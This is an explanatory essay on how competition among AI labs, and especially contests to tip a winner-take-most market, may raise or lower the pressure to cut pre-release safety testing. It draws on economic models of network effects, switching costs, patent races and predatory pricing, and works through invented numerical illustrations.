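# When Competition to Dominate a Market Puts the Most Pressure on AI Safety

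## Competing for a market and competing within it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies build general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce software and carry out many other tasks. These companies, often called labs, compete for customers and investment. They also do safety work, which means finding out how a new model could cause harm, or help someone else cause it, and adding safeguards. This work takes time, so a lab that spends longer on it than its rivals may reach customers after them.

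The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists competition among the reasons why markets may produce too little safety. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and a lab that holds a model back for extra testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. This claim is that competition makes the choice between speed and safety harder, and it doesn't specify when the pressure is greatest. Any temptation to cut safety work might be constant for as long as labs have rivals, or it might be stronger at some times than others.

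The pressure that competition puts on AI safety may vary. In March 2026 Axios reported, in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. The company would now delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Under a rule like that, a lab's willingness to delay depends on its position relative to its rivals, though the rule doesn't show when the pressure not to delay is strongest. Economists have studied a related question for decades, mostly about prices, and their answer depends on how the firms compete.

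### Bidding for the whole market

Harold Demsetz, an American economist, brought the distinction into modern economics with *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). He wrote about services such as electricity supply, where one set of wires down a street costs less than two, so a single company ends up serving everybody. Demsetz argued that companies can still compete by bidding for the right to serve the area, and that if enough of them bid, the winner's price will be close to its costs. This challenged the usual conclusion that governments must control a single supplier's prices. Demsetz credited the principle to Edwin Chadwick, a Victorian social reformer who in 1859 had contrasted competition "for the field" with competition within it.

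Competition for the market is a contest over who will become the dominant supplier. For example, when a town invites bids for ten years of refuse collection, companies improve their offers until the deadline, then one wins the contract and the others look for work elsewhere. Competition in the market is continuing rivalry among several suppliers, none of which expects to take nearly all the customers. The town's bakeries compete this way. A bakery that burns its bread one day loses that day's trade but can win most of it back the next.

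Many contests for a market have no invitation to bid and no deadline. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* recounts the fight between two high-definition videodisc formats, Blu-ray and HD-DVD. Buyers didn't want a player that couldn't play the films they liked, so they waited until they could see a winner. In early 2008 the film studio Warner Bros. announced that it would stop releasing films on HD-DVD, and as studios abandoned the format, its players became virtually worthless. Economists call such a contest winner-take-most because the leading firm ends up with most of the profits. The missing deadline matters for the argument about safety. Bidders for a refuse contract know when bidding closes, but firms in a format war have to guess when the contest will be decided. A firm that cannot tell that the decision is near has no particular reason to hurry just then.

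### Why some markets tip and others stay divided

A firm's lead is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival in time, capability or customers. A market tips when one firm's lead becomes self-reinforcing and rivals can no longer easily reverse it. The pre-tipping window is the period when the market is close to tipping but the winner is not yet settled.

*Tipping* (2021), by the economics consultancy Oxera, identifies network effects as the most common cause of tipping. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1994) write in *Systems Competition and Network Effects* that popular products are inherently more valuable in markets with network effects.

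*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) uses a simple case to explain why an even split does not last. Buyers care only about using what others use, and half of them use product A while half use product B. Nobody gains by switching. Then, by accident, A gets slightly more than half. The next buyers who are free to choose pick A, which widens the gap and gives later buyers a stronger reason to do the same. The paper describes this pattern as "early instability and later lock-in".

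Network effects can also work through a second group, such as the people who write software for a machine. In the 1990s Sony attracted game developers to its PlayStation console by charging half the royalty that Nintendo did, and by June 1997 the PlayStation had 285 games against 17 for the Nintendo 64. In *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta built a model that can be run with and without such effects. When the simulated buyers cared only mildly about the choice of games, the cheaper Nintendo machine gained the larger share over time. When they cared a great deal, the market swung abruptly to Sony, which took about 83 per cent. Chicago Booth puts the rise in market concentration due to network effects at 23 percentage points or more. Even equal libraries of games would not have guaranteed an even split, because buyers who expect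 one console to win will buy it and so make it win.

Learning from users can produce a similar loop. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish across-user learning, where one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from within-user learning, where a customer's data improves the product only for that customer. Across-user learning attracts new customers much as a network effect does. The loop may be weak, however. In a companion article, *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

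Economies of scale also favor large firms. A firm that has to spend heavily before its first sale can spread that cost over more customers as it grows, which lets it undercut smaller rivals. Cambridge's Bennett School (2019) attributes the dominance of companies such as Google and Facebook to large upfront costs combined with network effects.

Switching costs are the money, effort or relearning it takes for a customer to move from one supplier to another. They can be large even for trivial goods. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study in which households behaved as though changing breakfast cereal brands cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Lock-in occurs when switching costs or habits keep customers with a supplier even when a rival is better. It is seldom absolute. Andy Grove, when he ran the chipmaker Intel, reckoned that an incompatible newcomer had to be ten times better to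 succeed.

Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model of switching costs has two firms, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs either firm $10 per period, and switching firms costs the customer $3. In the second period the existing supplier can charge just under $13, because the rival cannot profitably charge less than $10 and the customer would also have to pay the $3 to switch. Both firms anticipate that profit, so they compete for the customer in the first period until the price falls to $7. Over the two periods the customer pays $20, which equals the cost of the service. The winning firm takes a $3 loss in the first period to gain the customer and recovers it in the second, once the customer is tied to it. Much of the case for a peak in pressure on AI safety rests on an analogy with that first-period loss.

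Switching costs alone do not lead one firm to dominate a market, and may even keep the market divided. A firm that already has many customers, and must charge new ones the same price, often prefers to keep its price high and profit from the customers it has. Its smaller rivals then win the new customers, so large market shares tend to shrink and small ones to grow.

Differences in taste also keep markets divided, as they do for bakeries, provided that buyers value those differences more than using the same product as other people. Markets are also less likely to tip when buyers use several suppliers at once. Philip Marsden, in slides on digital platforms, says that network effects may tip a market when buyers don't do this and products don't work together. If followers can copy most of what the leader does, a lead attracts few extra customers and fades. In a fast-growing market, existing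 customers are less of an advantage because most future buyers have not yet chosen a supplier.

Researchers disagree about which of these forces is stronger in AI. Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, wrote that foundation models "appear to compete for the market", but noted that a model learns less from its ten-millionth user than from its first.

### What safety work takes

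AI labs begin their safety work by testing models before release. Developers run standard tests for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and organise red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's findings depend on how many rounds of attack it makes and how much access it has. A short exercise can therefore find no problems even when the model is unsafe.

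Labs may then give a model to a limited group of users before opening it to everyone, monitor how people use it, and secure it against theft or tampering. Many have also made "if-then" commitments, which set stopping points in advance. For example, if a test shows that a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, the lab will add specified safeguards before going further. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development at the level it labels "Critical" until safeguards are adequate. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks.

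Much of this safety work cannot start until there is a nearly finished model to examine, and the steps depend on one another. The labs' frameworks commonly call for an evaluation before safeguards are added and an assessment of the remaining risk afterwards. If the results are bad, the lab has to fix the problems and test again.

Safety steps affect a lab in different ways. An extra week of testing delays the launch. Staged access doesn't change the launch date but makes most customers wait, and monitoring requires staff and computing power more than time. A stopping point has almost no effect until a model reaches it, when it may delay the lab by months. Cutting corners means dropping, shortening or weakening a step that the lab would have taken if it had no rivals. Retiring a useless test is not cutting corners, although the two can look alike from outside.

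### Safety pressure, and why it is not harm

Safety pressure is how much a lab's competitive position improves when it does one unit less safety work. Let *W*(*s*) be the profit a lab can expect from the market when it does *s* weeks of safety work, ignoring the cost of any accident. The pressure is then −d*W*/d*s*, the rate at which expected profit rises as the lab cuts safety work. As an invented example, suppose the market is worth $10 billion to whoever wins it, and dropping the eighth week of testing would raise a lab's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. The pressure on the eighth week is $200 million. If dropping that week would not change the lab's chance of winning, the pressure on it would be zero, no matter how much the market is worth.

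Whether the lab gives in also depends on how much the eighth week is worth to it in lawsuits avoided, reputation and the convictions of its staff. Competition can even favor caution, when customers reward restraint. Axios noted that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A few days of downloads prove little, and the refusal concerned a customer's use of the models rather than testing, but the example is enough to show that whether competition discourages or encourages caution is an empirical question.

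Harm is separate from pressure, since the same $200 million of pressure might bear on a model that checks spelling or on one that can break into computer networks. The damage from skipping a test depends on what the model can do, whether the test would have caught the fault, and how many people use the model. Much of that damage falls on outsiders, as Bengio and colleagues stress, so it does not appear in the lab's accounts. A lab can also skip a check during intense competition and have the resulting accident two years later, when competition has eased, so a list of accidents is a poor guide to when the pressure was highest.

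### Two patterns that could turn out to be wrong

The peak pattern is the prediction that, when firms compete for a market, pressure on safety rises as the market nears tipping, peaks in the window before it tips, and then drops. After the drop, the winner may have slack, meaning freedom to spend time and money on aims other than holding off rivals. The winner might not spend any of that slack on safety, but the pressure could still have peaked before the market tipped.

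When labs compete within a market, a lab loses roughly a week of sales for each week it delays a release, whether this year or next, and no single release decides who survives. The pressure on safety should therefore stay fairly steady rather than build towards a climax, though a lab may still rush one launch because a rival's is days away.

Economists have published accounts of tipping and of fierce early competition for customers, but extending them to safety work is an inference. Farrell and Klemperer write that firms fight for early customers mainly with low prices, "but perhaps also in less efficient ways", and a shortened test could be one of those ways. Their models, though, concern prices and compatibility. A firm may be more willing to skip a test than to cut its price, because it bears the loss from a low price itself, while the harm from a skipped test may fall on strangers.

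The disagreement is about when the pressure comes, and neither pattern implies more of it in total. For example, again with invented numbers, a steady 2 units per quarter for ten quarters adds up to 20, and so do two quarters at 6 units followed by eight at 1.

The peak pattern is wrong if labs in a close, unsettled contest give up no more safety work than they did earlier, or if they make their heaviest cuts long before any of them is close to winning. Separately, the prediction of slack is wrong if a firm that has clearly won keeps rushing. It might do so because it expects a challenger. Equitable Growth's *Antitrust remedies to the domination of digital platform technologies* describes digital markets as passing through repeated wars, such as the one in which Facebook displaced Myspace, so a market may have more than one pre-tipping window. The steady pattern is wrong if safety work shrinks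 year after year in a market that stays divided, or if it collapses around a few releases as badly as it would before tipping.

All of these tests need a date for the tipping point based on market shares, prices and the number of customers who switch. An observer who instead dates it by when labs hurried most will always find that haste peaked at the tipping point.

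## Why the gain from cutting safety can grow as a close contest nears its end

A small model of two firms can illustrate how pressure on safety work might build before a market tips, as the peak pattern predicts. The model is unpublished and uses invented numbers, but its central formula comes from statistical work on sport.

### Two firms and a clock

Two firms, A and B, compete for a prize *V*, the profit the winner will earn once the market has tipped. Firm A's lead is *x*, which is zero when the firms are level and negative when A is behind. Luck moves the lead up or down every month, for example when one firm's new product turns out better than expected or a large customer signs with the other. The contest ends after τ more months, and whichever firm is ahead then takes the whole prize.

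The random movement in one month is typically σ. Good and bad luck partly cancel over longer periods, so the typical movement grows with the square root of time, to σ√τ over τ months. If σ is 1, the lead typically moves by 1 unit in a month, 2 units in four months and about 3.5 units in a year. A firm that is 2 units ahead could easily lose its lead over a year, but a typical month of bad luck would erase only half of it.

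Firm A's chance of winning depends on its lead, *x*, relative to the typical size of the movement still to come, σ√τ. The chance is Φ(*x*/(σ√τ)), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a given point. *The implied volatility of a sports game* (Polson and Stern, 2015) uses this formula, with an extra term for one side's greater strength, to calculate a team's chance of winning partway through a match. If the two firms are level, Firm A has a 50 per cent chance. A lead half as large as the typical remaining movement raises this to 69 per cent, an equally large lead to 84 per cent, and a lead twice as large to 98 per cent.

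What matters for safety work is how much a slightly larger lead adds to those chances. That depends on φ, the height of the bell curve, which is about 0.40 in the middle, 0.24 at one typical movement from the middle and 0.05 at two. One more unit of lead is worth

*V* · φ(*x*/(σ√τ)) / (σ√τ)

to either firm. Leaving out *V* gives the contest sensitivity, which is how strongly a given lead changes a firm's odds of winning the prize. If a safety step costs a firm some of its lead, the pressure on that step is the value of a unit of lead multiplied by the number of units the step costs.

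As the end approaches, a firm is less likely to lose its lead through bad luck, so each extra unit of lead is worth more. But the trailing firm is also less likely to close an existing gap through good luck, and once the result is nearly certain, one more unit hardly matters. Level firms have no gap, so only the first effect applies to them.

Both effects appear in the betting on American football's 2013 Super Bowl, which Polson and Stern followed through the game. Baltimore led San Francisco by 15 points at half-time and scored a touchdown straight after the break, which raised its chance of winning, as implied by the betting, from about 90 to 95 per cent. Late in the game, San Francisco had almost caught up and was in position to take the lead, and Baltimore's chance had dropped to just above 30 per cent. San Francisco then failed to score on its next four plays, and Baltimore's chance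 rose to nearly 100 per cent. Those plays moved the odds far more than the touchdown had because they came at the end of a close game.

The assumption that leads drift at random fits some sports well. *Safe Leads and Lead Changes in Competitive Team Sports* (Clauset, Kogan and Redner, 2015) tested it on 40,747 games. Under this assumption, a professional basketball team that is 10 points ahead with just under eight minutes left has a 90 per cent chance of never losing its lead, as does a team that is 18 points ahead at half-time. (The chance of winning is about 95 per cent, because a team that is caught still has an even chance.) The predictions were accurate for basketball and hockey, but in American football small leads were safer than predicted, possibly because many of the teams were badly mismatched. Firms may well be mismatched too, so the sports data support the assumption only as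 a starting point.

### Level firms and firms that are apart

Let the prize be 100 and σ be 1. The table gives the value of one more unit of lead.

| Months left | Firms level | 1 unit apart | 2 units apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 16.3 | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 17.6 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 19.5 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 39.9 | 24.2 | 5.4 |

For level firms, the value more than triples between twelve months and one month before the end. For firms 2 units apart, it rises slightly to a peak of 12.1 with four months left, then falls to 5.4 with one month left, when the leader has a 98 per cent chance of winning. In general, the value peaks when the typical remaining movement equals the gap, which happens *x*²/σ² months before the end, so the peak is earlier and lower when the gap is wider. The leader and the follower have the same figure because any increase in one firm's chance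 of winning reduces the other's by the same amount.

Suppose each firm has a safety test to run, and skipping it saves enough time to gain 0.25 units of lead. Skipping also adds a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would lose the firm 100, an expected loss of 5. The firm does better by skipping the test whenever a quarter of the figure in the table is more than 5.

With twelve months left, level firms would gain 2.9 by skipping the test, so they run it. The gain passes 5 when about four months remain and reaches 10.0 with one month left. Firms 2 units apart would never gain more than 3.0 and never skip. Firms 1 unit apart start skipping a little under three months before the end, and both resume testing about two weeks before it, when the leader's position is secure enough. These differences come only from the time left and the gap between the firms, since the test and the accident are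 the same throughout.

If both firms skip the test, each takes on a 5 per cent risk and the lead doesn't change. Either firm would still have done worse by being the only one to run the test, because it would have fallen 0.25 units behind when that mattered most.

### Why pressure does not rise in every contest

The column for level firms covers only contests that stay level, and most don't, so it doesn't show that pressure rises in all contests as they near their end. If a thousand contests start level with twelve months to go, the typical gap after nine months is 3 units, and at that distance a unit of lead is worth only 5.1. In the minority that are still nearly level, it is worth about 23. The average over all thousand is 11.5, the same as at the start and at every other date.

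An extra lead of 0.25 units changes the winner only when a firm would otherwise have lost by less than that. Among the thousand contests, the number of such narrow defeats is the same whether the firm gains the extra lead in the first month or the eleventh. As time passes, firms learn which contests are likely to finish close, and the pressure to cut safety rises in those contests and falls in the others.

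Aoyagi's *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (2010) contains a similar result. Two workers compete for a promotion over two stages, and after the first stage their employer decides what to tell them about who is ahead. If the workers learn the score, they try hardest in the second stage when the score is close. But the benefit of a little more effort, averaged over all the possible scores after the first stage, is the same whatever the employer tells them.

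Aoyagi's result also suggests that pressure peaks only if firms can see how close they are. Firms that started level and learned nothing about the gap could go only by the average, so a unit of lead would be worth 11.5 to them in every month, and they would never skip the test in the example. AI labs may be partly in this position, since they don't see all of each other's unreleased work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of AI firms that try to hold each other to a slower pace, assumes that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. Hidden progress has a drawback in that model, because a longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

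The amount of safety work that firms drop can change even when average pressure is constant. Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, finds that telling contestants the score leaves their average effort unchanged if each extra unit of effort is harder than the last by the same amount. If that amount grows as effort increases, telling them the score lowers average effort, because contestants in close contests add less effort than those in one-sided contests give up. If that amount shrinks, telling them the score raises average effort.

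If a firm must either run a test or skip it, it skips when the gain from doing so exceeds the expected accident cost, so the timing of the cuts depends on that cost. With an expected cost of 5, no firm skips until about four months remain, and with two months left firms are skipping in about 29 per cent of the thousand contests. With an expected cost of 2.5, all the firms skip at the start, when the gain is 2.9, and they return to testing as their contests become one-sided. Firms are still skipping in about 68 per cent of contests with six months left, but in only 38 per cent with one month left. Across a whole set of contests, then, the cuts come late only if the expected accident cost is high enough to deter firms from skipping at the start.

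Firms that can choose when to cut have a further reason to wait. Suppose the expected cost is 2.5, a firm can drop only one test all year, and its rival drops none. Dropping the test at once brings an average net gain of 0.4. Waiting until one month before the end, and then dropping it only if the contest is close enough to justify the risk, brings an average net gain of 1.7, because the firm keeps its test and avoids the risk in one-sided contests. Waiting works only if the firm still has a test to drop at the end. Much safety work cannot start until a model is nearly finished, so the timing of cuts may depend on the release schedule as much as on the market.

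### When nobody knows the date

So far, both firms have known when the contest would end. We can model a contest without a deadline, such as a format war, by having the market tip at random, with about a one-in-twelve chance each month. The average wait is still twelve months, but because the chance is the same every month, the expected remaining wait stays at twelve months however long the firms have already waited.

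A unit of lead is now worth 20.4 to level firms in every month until the market tips. (The formula is *V*√(λ/2)/σ, where λ is the monthly rate of tipping, here 1/12.) The value is higher than the 11.5 for level firms that know they have exactly a year, because a market that might tip at any time might tip next week, and a small lead would then decide the contest. For firms 2 units apart, the value is 9.0 in every month.

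In this version, the pressure to cut safety rises as the firms draw level and falls as they move apart, and either can happen in any month. Level firms would gain 5.1 by skipping the test, slightly more than the expected loss of 5, so they would skip it whether it was the first month or the last. A gap of even a tenth of a unit would be enough to make them keep the test.

Banerjee, Markovich and Seccia (2019), in *The Endgame*, find the same contrast in a different game. Two players choose at each moment how much to attack or defend, and the one with more points at the end wins. If both know when the game will end, their choices change as time runs down, even if the score stays the same. If the game can stop at any moment with a fixed probability, their choices depend only on the score.

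The war in Afghanistan prompted the work by Banerjee and colleagues. In December 2009 President Obama announced that American troops would begin to leave in July 2011. Attacks rose sharply and then gradually declined, though some had expected the Taliban to wait for the withdrawal. Banerjee and colleagues don't claim to explain the war, which had many other influences. Attack and defence also take the same resources in their game, so it can help explain when players change their behaviour but not how much effort or safety they give up.

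AI labs have no announced tipping date, but they may see signs that one is near, such as large customers signing long contracts. If such signs raised the monthly chance of tipping from one in twelve to about one in three, a unit of lead would be worth 40.8 to level firms, twice as much as before. The pressure to cut safety would then peak at a particular time again, and the timing would depend on what the labs believed about the market. Labs that wrongly expected the market to tip would feel the same pressure as labs that expected it correctly, until they changed their minds.

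### A pool of profit every month

For competition in the market, suppose instead that the two firms share a new pool of profit *F* each month, and that firm A's share is Φ(*x*). Firms that are level get half each, while a firm 1 unit ahead gets 84 per cent. Suppose also that a unit of lead lasts four months before the rival copies whatever produced it.

When the firms are level, one more unit of lead adds about 0.4*F* to each month's profit, or about 1.6*F* over the four months. With *F* at 8, that is 12.8. Skipping the test gains 0.25 units of lead, worth 3.2, which is less than the expected cost of 5, so the firms run the test every month.

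A pool of 8 a month comes to 96 a year, close to the single prize of 100, so the two kinds of competition can be compared directly. With twelve months left, level firms competing for the single prize have slightly less to gain from skipping the test than firms sharing the monthly pool (2.9 against 3.2). With one month left, they have about three times as much to gain as firms sharing the pool, because a small lead at the end decides who wins the single prize, while no single month is decisive when firms share a pool.

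The incentive to skip the test can be strong even when it is steady. With *F* at 15, skipping is worth 6.0, and level firms skip the test every month indefinitely. Firms competing for the single prize of 100 gain more than that from skipping only when less than three months remain. Firms in the divided market start to skip when the pool exceeds about 12.5, and how long a lead lasts matters as much as the size of the pool. If a lead lasted eight months instead of four, a pool of 8 would be enough. A divided market with large profits and slow-to-copy products could therefore produce less safety work over several years than a contest that ends in a brief rush.

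Real markets may combine the two kinds of prize, since firms earn money while they compete and the winner earns more afterwards. *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989), an abandoned, unpublished draft, allows for both a benefit in each period and a final "balloon" payment. In its model, both players try hardest when they are even, as in the illustration.

### What the model leaves out

The model's largest simplification is that a lead only drifts until the contest ends, whereas in a market that tips, a lead makes itself larger. Suppose any lead also grows on its own by about a tenth each month. A unit of lead is then worth 18.7 to level firms with twelve months left, 26.6 with three and 41.9 with one. Pressure still rises towards the end, but it starts much higher because a small early advantage has time to grow. Level firms would begin to skip the test with about eight months left instead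 of four. If leads instead faded by about a fifth each month, the figures would be 1.4, 15.1 and 35.0, and almost all the pressure would come at the end. Strong network effects can therefore make a contest more likely to tip while spreading the pressure over a longer period beforehand.

The model also leaves out the cost of firms' later work. Drawing level is less attractive because the firm must then keep competing hard, and a firm that falls behind may give up. Equilibrium models, in which each firm chooses its prices or effort in response to the other's, include these effects. In the model in *To Fight or to Give Up?*, effort is high when two players are tied and collapses quickly once one leads.

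With more than two firms, pressure may peak more than once. *Large Tournament Games* (2018) calculates how hard players work when there are many of them and their rewards depend on their rank at a deadline. Effort is high at the start, when many players are level, then low for a long stretch, then high again near the deadline. A market with many similar entrants might also see an early rush that a two-firm model leaves out.

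Firms in the model always gain 0.25 units by skipping a test, but some shortcuts are gambles that may put a firm further behind. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) shows that a player who is losing badly will take such gambles before dropping out, even when their average return is poor. The leader sometimes gambles too when the follower is about to give up. Risky choices could therefore peak late in contests that are no longer close, where the illustration shows almost no pressure to cut safety.

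There is also evidence that the leader and the follower behave differently. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, possibly because they had less to lose. In the race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the player with the most progress at the end wins a prize of 100. Each unsafe choice adds to the risk of a setback, which only the winner faces.

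Adding that rule to the illustration changes the result. A firm 2 units behind with one month left has almost no chance of winning the prize, so a 5 per cent risk of losing it lowers the firm's expected payoff by only about 0.2. The firm gains more than 1 by skipping the test, so it skips. The leader keeps its test because skipping would risk a prize it is almost sure to win.

An accident might also destroy the prize for both firms, for example by turning customers or governments against the whole technology. Each firm would then have to worry about the other's shortcuts as well as its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this danger from the value of winning.

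## What economic models and evidence say about timing in tipping markets

In many published economic models, firms choose their prices or effort, which the two firms in the closing-contest illustration did not. The firms in these models give up profit today for a better position later. The models are about prices and research spending, so applying them to safety work is an inference.

### Two networks and one new customer at a time

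*Dynamic Price Competition with Network Effects* (Cabral, 2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2011) models two firms that each run a network. In the main example, they have 100 customers between them. Each period a new customer arrives, and each firm quotes a price, possibly below cost, for joining its network. The newcomer picks a network and stays in it for life. Then one of the 101 customers, chosen at random with equal probability, dies. Customers prefer a larger network, and a firm earns more from each member as its network grows.

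A firm with *i* customers charges a newcomer

*p*(*i*) = *h*(*i*) − *w*(*i*)

where *h* is the markup the firm can get from this customer and *w* is the future profit it gains by winning the customer. Both are larger for a larger network. People will pay more to join it, which raises *h*. It also has more to lose, because the two firms earn more in total when one of them dominates, and this raises *w*.

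The resulting prices follow a U shape as a network grows. A very small network charges a high price because one more customer hardly improves its prospects, so it has little reason to offer a discount. A very large network charges a high price because newcomers will pay it. Prices are lowest when the firms split the market almost evenly. Cabral found the U shape by computer and could not prove it in general. When he removed the network effects, firms of every size charged the same price.

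The larger network is more likely to win each newcomer, but it also loses more customers to death. If network effects are strong, the advantage with newcomers outweighs the extra deaths when the firms are nearly even, so the gap between them tends to widen. When the firms are very unequal, the extra deaths outweigh the advantage, and the gap tends to narrow. The market therefore spends much of its time with one firm at around 80 per cent and the other at around 20. With network effects half as strong, the gap tends to close even when the firms are nearly even.

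If discounts indicate pressure, pressure is greatest when the firms are nearly level, whenever that happens. Cabral's market has no deadline and never tips permanently, because a run of luck can bring an 80–20 market back to an even split. The high price of a dominant network is weaker evidence that the pressure has gone, because it reflects what newcomers will pay, and winning another customer is still worth more to a large network than to a small one.

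### Selling below cost to gain experience

A lead can also grow through experience, because in many industries the cost of making a product falls as a firm makes more of it. This pattern is known as the learning curve. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, proved that when two firms are on such a curve, one may act in a way that looks predatory, selling at low prices until its rival leaves.

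*The Economics of Predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2014) extended that model by letting firms enter and leave the market, and calculated what they would do. In its main example, a firm's first unit costs 10 to make, and the cost falls by a quarter each time the firm's experience doubles, until more experience stops lowering it. One buyer arrives each period and either buys from one of the two firms or spends 10 on something else.

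They separate two reasons for a firm to charge less than it would if it cared only about today's profit. The advantage-building motive is the future profit the firm gains because a sale lowers its own costs. The advantage-denying motive is the future loss the firm avoids because its rival misses that sale and the lower costs it would bring. A monopolist whose costs fall with experience would have only the first motive.

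Prices are lowest when neither firm has sold anything. Each firm then charges −34.78, offering to pay the buyer almost 35 to take a product that costs 10 to make. The firm that gets the first sale keeps its price very low. Until its rival makes a sale, there is a 22 per cent chance each period that the rival leaves the market. By the fourth period the rival has most likely left, and the remaining firm raises its price to 8.62.

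The paper's pricing condition also gives the amount of future profit that depends on the next sale, counting both motives. In this example, this amount equals *c* − *p* + 1/(1 − *q*), where *c* is the cost of making the unit, *p* is the price and *q* is the firm's chance of making the sale. The prices in the table come from Besanko and colleagues, and the other two columns follow from their formulas.

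| Situation | Price | Chance of making the sale | Future profit at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has sold anything | −34.78 | 50% | 46.8 |
| Leader, one sale ahead | 0.08 | 97% | 43.2 |
| Follower, one sale behind | 3.63 | 3% | 7.4 |
| Leader, after the follower has left | 8.62 | 80% | 1.5 |

The amount at stake collapses once the rival has gone, much as the peak pattern predicts. But it is highest before the first sale, rather than building up over time, because one sale is enough to put a firm close to winning. The pre-tipping window therefore opens on the first day. The leader has almost as much at stake as it had when the firms were level, and about six times as much as the follower, because the leader stands to lose a monopoly while the follower can hope only for a share of a divided market. In the closing-contest illustration, the two firms' stakes were always equal.

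With identical costs and customers, Besanko and colleagues also found a milder equilibrium, in which both firms open at a price of 5.05. That is still below cost, but by the same formula only 6.9 of future profit is at stake. The follower catches up, neither firm leaves, and both end up charging 5.24. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the firms expect. If they expect very low prices to drive a rival out, they have reason to charge them, and the rival does leave. For some settings of the model, the researchers found as many as 221 equilibria.

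Costs and customers' tastes may therefore not be enough to predict whether or when pressure will peak. Fierce contests are more common in the model when the learning curve is steep, the products are similar, and a firm that leaves can recover more of its investment. The calculations cover only two firms. Besanko and colleagues note that with more than two, driving out a rival helps every survivor, so each firm may prefer to leave the expense to another.

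### Racing by working harder

Safety work takes time and staff, so research races may be a closer comparison than price wars. In models of these races, firms choose how hard to work, and the first to finish gets a prize such as a patent.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which progress depends partly on luck and each firm responds to the other's position. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds similar results for a two-stage race. The firm that completes the first stage works harder than its rival, and if the rival catches up, both increase their effort.

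More effort doesn't necessarily reduce safety. A firm that hires extra engineers near the end of the competition may leave its testing unchanged, or even speed it up by adding testers. The models are relevant to safety only if the extra effort takes resources from safety work, for example if the firm moves testers to product development. That is plausible when skilled staff are scarce, but the models don't establish it.

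Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny lead can end a race at once, which casts doubt on the whole idea of a pre-tipping window. Suppose, for illustration, that a patent is worth $15 million and takes ten months of work at $1 million a month. Neither of two firms can work faster, and one started a day before the other. If both carry on, the first firm wins by a day and the second loses $10 million. The second firm foresees this and drops out immediately, so the first has no rival and no need to hurry.

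In such a race, the contest is hardly ever close with the winner still undecided. Any rush would have to come before the race, as labs try to start a day earlier. A lab in that position would be most tempted to cut corners at the beginning, on any checks that kept it from gaining a visible head start, and would feel little pressure later.

The result depends on the follower being certain that it can't overtake the leader. The follower has a reason to stay if luck might put it in front, or if it can make progress that the leader doesn't notice. AI research is uncertain and labs keep much of their work private, so a lead of one day is unlikely to end a contest between them, though a lead of a year might. The more predictable progress becomes, and the more easily labs can see each other's, the shorter the window should be.

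Laboratory experiments give these models mixed support. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had people play a version of Harris and Vickers's race. Players who were level invested more as they neared the end, as the peak pattern would suggest, but investment rose with progress in general, so being level near the end may not have been the cause. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the size of the gap mostly didn't affect investment in the way the theory predicts. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that average effort was highest among tied players. The evidence that rivals try harder when level is therefore stronger than the evidence that leaders outwork followers, but neither experiment involved anything like a safety test.

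### How a skipped test differs from a low price

A firm that skips a test and a firm that cuts its price both give something up now for a better position later, but they are otherwise less alike than the analogy implies.

Customers respond to a low price, but most can't tell whether a firm ran its final round of tests. Skipping the tests wins customers only if it frees something useful, such as a week of time or computing power for another training run. If the launch date depends on something else, the firm gains nothing. Rivals can't see that the tests were skipped either, so they can't match the move as they would a price cut, although they may assume the worst and skip their own. Where customers do check, as a bank might before buying software, skipping tests can lose sales.

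A firm in Besanko and colleagues' model that pays a buyer 35 to take its product is also spending its own money, whereas the harm from a skipped test may fall on outsiders. A firm that ignores their losses has a cheap way to compete and will use it when much less is at stake. Safety cuts could therefore begin earlier than a price war and outlast it, which would flatten the peak. (Whether a winner restores its safety work is a separate question.)

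A serious AI accident could destroy the market that firms are competing for, whereas a price war may bankrupt a company but leaves the customers in place. The risk of such an accident should restrain a firm most when it is close to winning, because it then has the most to lose. That restraint would make the pressure on safety less likely to peak late in the competition.

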